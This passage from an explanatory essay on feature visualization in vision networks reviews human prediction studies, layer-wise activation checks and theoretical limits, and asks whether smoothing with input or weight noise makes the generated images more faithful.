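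The essay compares the adjusting done in feature visualization with psychology, where researchers who try many analyses and report the significant one can find effects that don't exist. Such exploration is fine unless someone presents it as a test of a hypothesis. Much of the adjusting aims to remove fine patterns, but the essay notes that nobody has conclusively shown that networks ignore these patterns in real photographs.

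The same problem can arise when choosing how much smoothing to use. Suppose ten noise levels work equally well, and a small panel measures how often people recognize the images from each, with a random error of 5 percentage points. The highest-scoring level will on average look 7.7 points better than it is. Fixing the noise level first and then testing it on new classes would remove this bias.

In *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, Offert (2017) calls regularization a kind of interpretation that happens before anyone looks at the image. He discusses a Yahoo classifier that separates pornographic pictures from ones suitable for a workplace. Gabriel Goh generated images that the classifier scored as least pornographic, and they showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery. Almost any picture is non-pornographic, so there is no obvious reason for landscapes.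 Goh suspected that the training data included them as negative examples. But he used a learned generator, which may have contributed some of the scenery, so we can't tell from the pictures alone whether he was right.

The reply to this objection is that unconstrained images are unrepresentative too. Zhou and colleagues argue that optimization can produce strongly activating images outside the range of natural ones. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, give an example from a model that predicts brain activity. The predicted response of a face-selective brain region to images optimized for it was about four times its predicted response to a face photograph. They interpret these images as exaggerated stimuli, not as typical faces.

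Both arguments seem right, so we shouldn't trust either static or a pleasing picture based on its appearance alone. The best test depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a classifier handles ordinary photographs should test predictions about photographs. Someone worried about adversarial examples has good reason to study the static.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict the responses of channels inside GoogLeNet. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. They also saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating reference images, which were either other photographs or synthetic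 images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

In the main experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. So the synthetic images were informative, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs, and were slower and less confident.

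A second experiment with 23 participants found a wider gap, 72% against 91%. When people saw only one strongly activating reference image, the figures were about 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than laypeople, and performance did not improve significantly on channels hand-picked for their especially clear visualizations.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references when the questions are also about photographs, though Borowski and colleagues argue that explanations are mainly needed for natural inputs. They made the task as easy as they could by taking the two photographs from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

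### Predicting the effect of hiding part of a photograph

People can do well on that task without knowing what causes the response. If a channel detects dogs' eyes, people shown reference images of dogs will choose a dog over a car, even if they never notice the eyes. Supporters of feature visualization claim that synthetic images isolate the cause.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed participants two copies of the same photograph, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square hiding a different part. They placed one square to keep the channel's activation as high as possible and the other to make it as low as possible. Participants chose the copy they thought still activated the channel more.

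The experiment involved 323 online participants and two of the researchers. The online participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with the alternatives, including ordinary photographs, and 60% with no references. Always choosing the copy with the main object in view would have scored 63%. The two researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

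Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but showed no sign of the special advantage claimed for them. A test with smaller squares might still reveal that advantage, because these were too large to separate an eye from the rest of a small face.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 174 participants and units from the output layer. The experiment compared MACO with other visualizations and included a control group that saw none. Both the type of visualization and the network significantly affected the odds of a correct answer. MACO's search includes weak pixel noise, so people have already been tested with images from a noise-smoothed objective. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the noise from the effects of MACO's other components.

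### Nine networks and a clue about pixel noise

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the two-photograph task to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% on every network. Synthetic references helped less on every network where the researchers tested them.

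The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the photographs in the questions from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and the corresponding low end, instead of the extremes. Accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance. With photographs as references, participants' confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks, but with synthetic images this held for two at most.

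Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were significantly more useful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, though still far less useful than photographs. The result suggests that the clearer images of robust networks are also more informative. It doesn't show that smoothing would help on an ordinary network, because the researchers changed the network and kept the objective the same.

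Zimmermann and colleagues left vision transformers out of the synthetic part of their study because standard methods gave no coherent images for these networks. The recipe of Ghiasi and colleagues, which includes strong pixel noise, did give coherent images, but they became unintelligible again when Zimmermann's team removed or weakened the noise. Ghiasi's team hadn't reported this comparison. It is the most direct evidence so far that input noise can determine whether images from an ordinary network are readable, though the evidence is only visual, since nobody scored the images.

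Zimmermann's team considered the noise step hard to justify because they saw it as a random search for activating images. That description fits only if the noise stays in the image from one step to the next, and in a smoothed search it doesn't. Either way, a human test would have been valuable, because if people could predict a transformer's responses from these images, it would matter less how the program had found them.

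### Elimination, pointing and describing

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants should have been right about half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. They could use the weakly activating references to rule out a photograph. For example, if those references show corn and so does one of the two photographs, the other is the better choice.

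Measuring each network from its own baseline reverses their order in the 2023 study. ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ResNet-50 was 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its own. Smoothing could cause the same problem because it would change both the weakly and strongly activating synthetic images, so each kind of smoothing would need its own baseline.

Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others that people cannot answer by elimination. In the first, people click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to be active. A click on a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100. In the second, people describe the feature in their own words. The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers.

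The median click score was 86 for an ordinary supervised transformer and 71 for DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels. Yet people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, even though their descriptions of the same feature agreed less than for any other model. A visualization method could likewise raise people's confidence without improving their understanding. The participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heat maps together, so the study doesn't show how much the MACO image contributed.

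Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL with 58 people, who rated how well images fitted a given word, compared images of inner neurons with photographs, and described images freely. Free description is the hardest task because it gives no hint of the answer, and VITAL's images did clearly better than those of the other methods. But free description mainly tests whether an image resembles its class. VITAL works from photographs of that class, so people could name an image correctly even if the classifier ignored half of what the image shows.

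A label can mislead in a similar way, as Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke found in *Probing the Probes* (2025). They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect concepts such as "horse" from a network's internal activations. They then trained a second set on images that the first set had wrongly accepted, without any examples of the concept. The second set still detected the concepts with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first. A "horse" probe may therefore rely heavily on things that usually accompany horses, and a user who expects a horse may not notice.

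Such pairs of probes could also be used to test smoothing. A program would make images for both probes, with and without smoothing, and people would use them to predict which photographs the two probes classify differently. If smoothing made both probes' images look like ordinary horses, it would have hidden the difference between the probes.

### A human test of smoothing

None of these human studies varied input noise or weight noise while keeping everything else fixed, and the NoiseGrad researchers did not score their images. The task with the hidden squares would suit such an experiment because it uses no weakly activating references. Three groups of participants could each see images from a different search: one without smoothing, one with input noise and one with weight noise. All the images would be for the same units of one ordinary network. A fourth group would see photographs, and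 a fifth would see no references. The three searches should use the same penalties and the same number of gradient computations.

If smoothed images helped people better predict a unit's responses, particularly to photographs that activate it only moderately, that would count in favour of smoothing. There is some reason to expect this, because a smoothed search tends to select images whose neighbours also score highly, and such images may reflect a response that extends to more photographs. If people found the smoothed images clearer but predicted no better, smoothing would have improved only the images' appearance. If they predicted worse, smoothing would probably have removed something the network uses.

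The experiment would have to be large. In the 2021 study, the margin of error for synthetic images was about 4 points. The difference between two such groups has a margin of about 5.7 points, so a real improvement of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the 5.7-point margin to 3 points would take about three and a half times as much data.

### Comparing activity layer by layer

A test that needs no participants comes from Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*. If a visualization of "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats, and not only in the last layer. They fed class visualizations and photographs through GoogLeNet and computed rank correlations between the activations in each layer. They then put these correlations on a common scale:

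(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

Here r_vis compares a visualization with photographs of its class, r_same compares photographs of the same class with each other, and r_diff compares photographs of different classes. A result of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. If r_same is 0.5, r_diff is 0.2 and r_vis is 0.23, the result is 0.1.

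The values were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The network therefore processes the visualization largely differently from a photograph of a cat, even though it gives both a high "cat" score. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images, and recommend using them to explore ideas but not to confirm those ideas. They also show that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations misleading while hardly changing how it handles photographs.

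A value of 1 may be too strict a target, because photographs of cats often have sofas and carpets in common, which a good visualization of "cat" might rightly leave out. Differences in the early layers are less worrying, because they may only reflect odd colours and textures. Values near 0 are more worrying in layers that respond to parts of objects, since a picture with a cat's ears and paws should activate some of the same units as a photograph that shows them.

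The published check used the standard GoogLeNet method, so it doesn't show what pixel noise or weight noise would add. Testing them would take little work. The program would run the finished images, without noise, through the original network and compare their values with those of unsmoothed images. Higher values in the middle layers would support smoothing. An increase only in the last layers would be much less convincing, because the standard images already do fairly well there.

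Weight noise might help if the unnatural route depends on large effects that nearly cancel, since small changes to the weights would disturb it. Averaging would not remove other unnatural routes. A useful control would be to blur the unsmoothed image slightly before running the check. If that raised the values just as much, the benefit could come from removing fine detail.

### What a maximum leaves open

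Geirhos's team also asked how much anyone can infer about a unit from its extremes, even with a perfect search. Suppose we know which images give the lowest and highest scores, and what those scores are. If we guess the midpoint of the two scores for any other image, we'll never be wrong by more than half the range. The team proves that, for several broad classes of functions, including neural networks, no method using only this information can guarantee a smaller error.

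For example, suppose two units each take a single input between 0 and 1. The first unit's score stays near 0 until the input reaches 0.99, then climbs steeply to 1. The second unit's score climbs steeply from 0 and stays near 1 once the input reaches 0.01. Both units score lowest at input 0 and highest at input 1, but at input 0.5 their scores differ by almost 1. Any guess at that score based only on the extremes must be off by nearly 0.5 for at least one of them.

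The proof concerns the worst case. People score above chance in the prediction studies, so real units must be more predictable than the worst case, at least with the help of what people already know about photographs. But the proof still rules out treating a maximizing image, however clean, as a full description of a unit.

Smoothing with input noise adds a little information because it limits how steep the objective can be. If the original score always lies between 0 and 1, the smoothed score can't change by more than about 0.4/σ per unit of distance. At σ = 0.5 this limit is 0.8, so the smoothed score stays above one half within a distance of about 0.6 from any image whose smoothed score is close to 1.

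That distance is tiny for images. Two photographs that differ by 0.25 in each of their 150,528 pixel values are 97 apart. The limit also applies only to the average over noisy copies, so the clean image's score could still be low. Weight noise gives no general limit of this kind because it averages over networks rather than neighbouring images.

### Units that respond to several unrelated things

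Even an accurate image can be incomplete, because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Geirhos and colleagues cite *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) on this point. One proposed reason is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

When a unit responds to more than one kind of image, smoothing can change which kind appears, because it can move the optimum from a narrow peak to a broad one. If a unit responds very strongly to a narrow range of cat faces and a little less strongly to a wide range of car fronts, the raw objective may peak at a cat and the smoothed one at a car. Both images could be clear, but each would show only one of the two things the unit responds to.

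The prediction tests can partly hide this. If half the questions about the unit concern cats and half concern cars, a person who has seen only the cat picture might get all the cat questions right and guess on the rest, scoring a respectable 75%. Researchers could sort the photographs that strongly activate a unit into groups and report accuracy for each group. This would make it easy to spot a smoothing method that improved accuracy on the cat questions but reduced it on the car questions.

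Making several images per unit also helps. *Feature Visualization* warns that even genuine examples can mislead if they show only one side of a feature, and Offert recommends avoiding single images. For the 2023 study, Zimmermann's team added a term to the objective that rewards differences between the images of a unit. They made this term as strong as they could while the images still activated the unit at least as much as the best photographs did. A smoothed search could include the same term, though averaging over several networks may still remove responses that only a few of them have.

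Another approach is to choose a better target than a single neuron. Zhou's and Colin's teams both used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, in the hope that each feature has only one meaning. If that works, a single image is less likely to leave out an unrelated meaning, but it still has to pass the same tests of prediction and internal activity.
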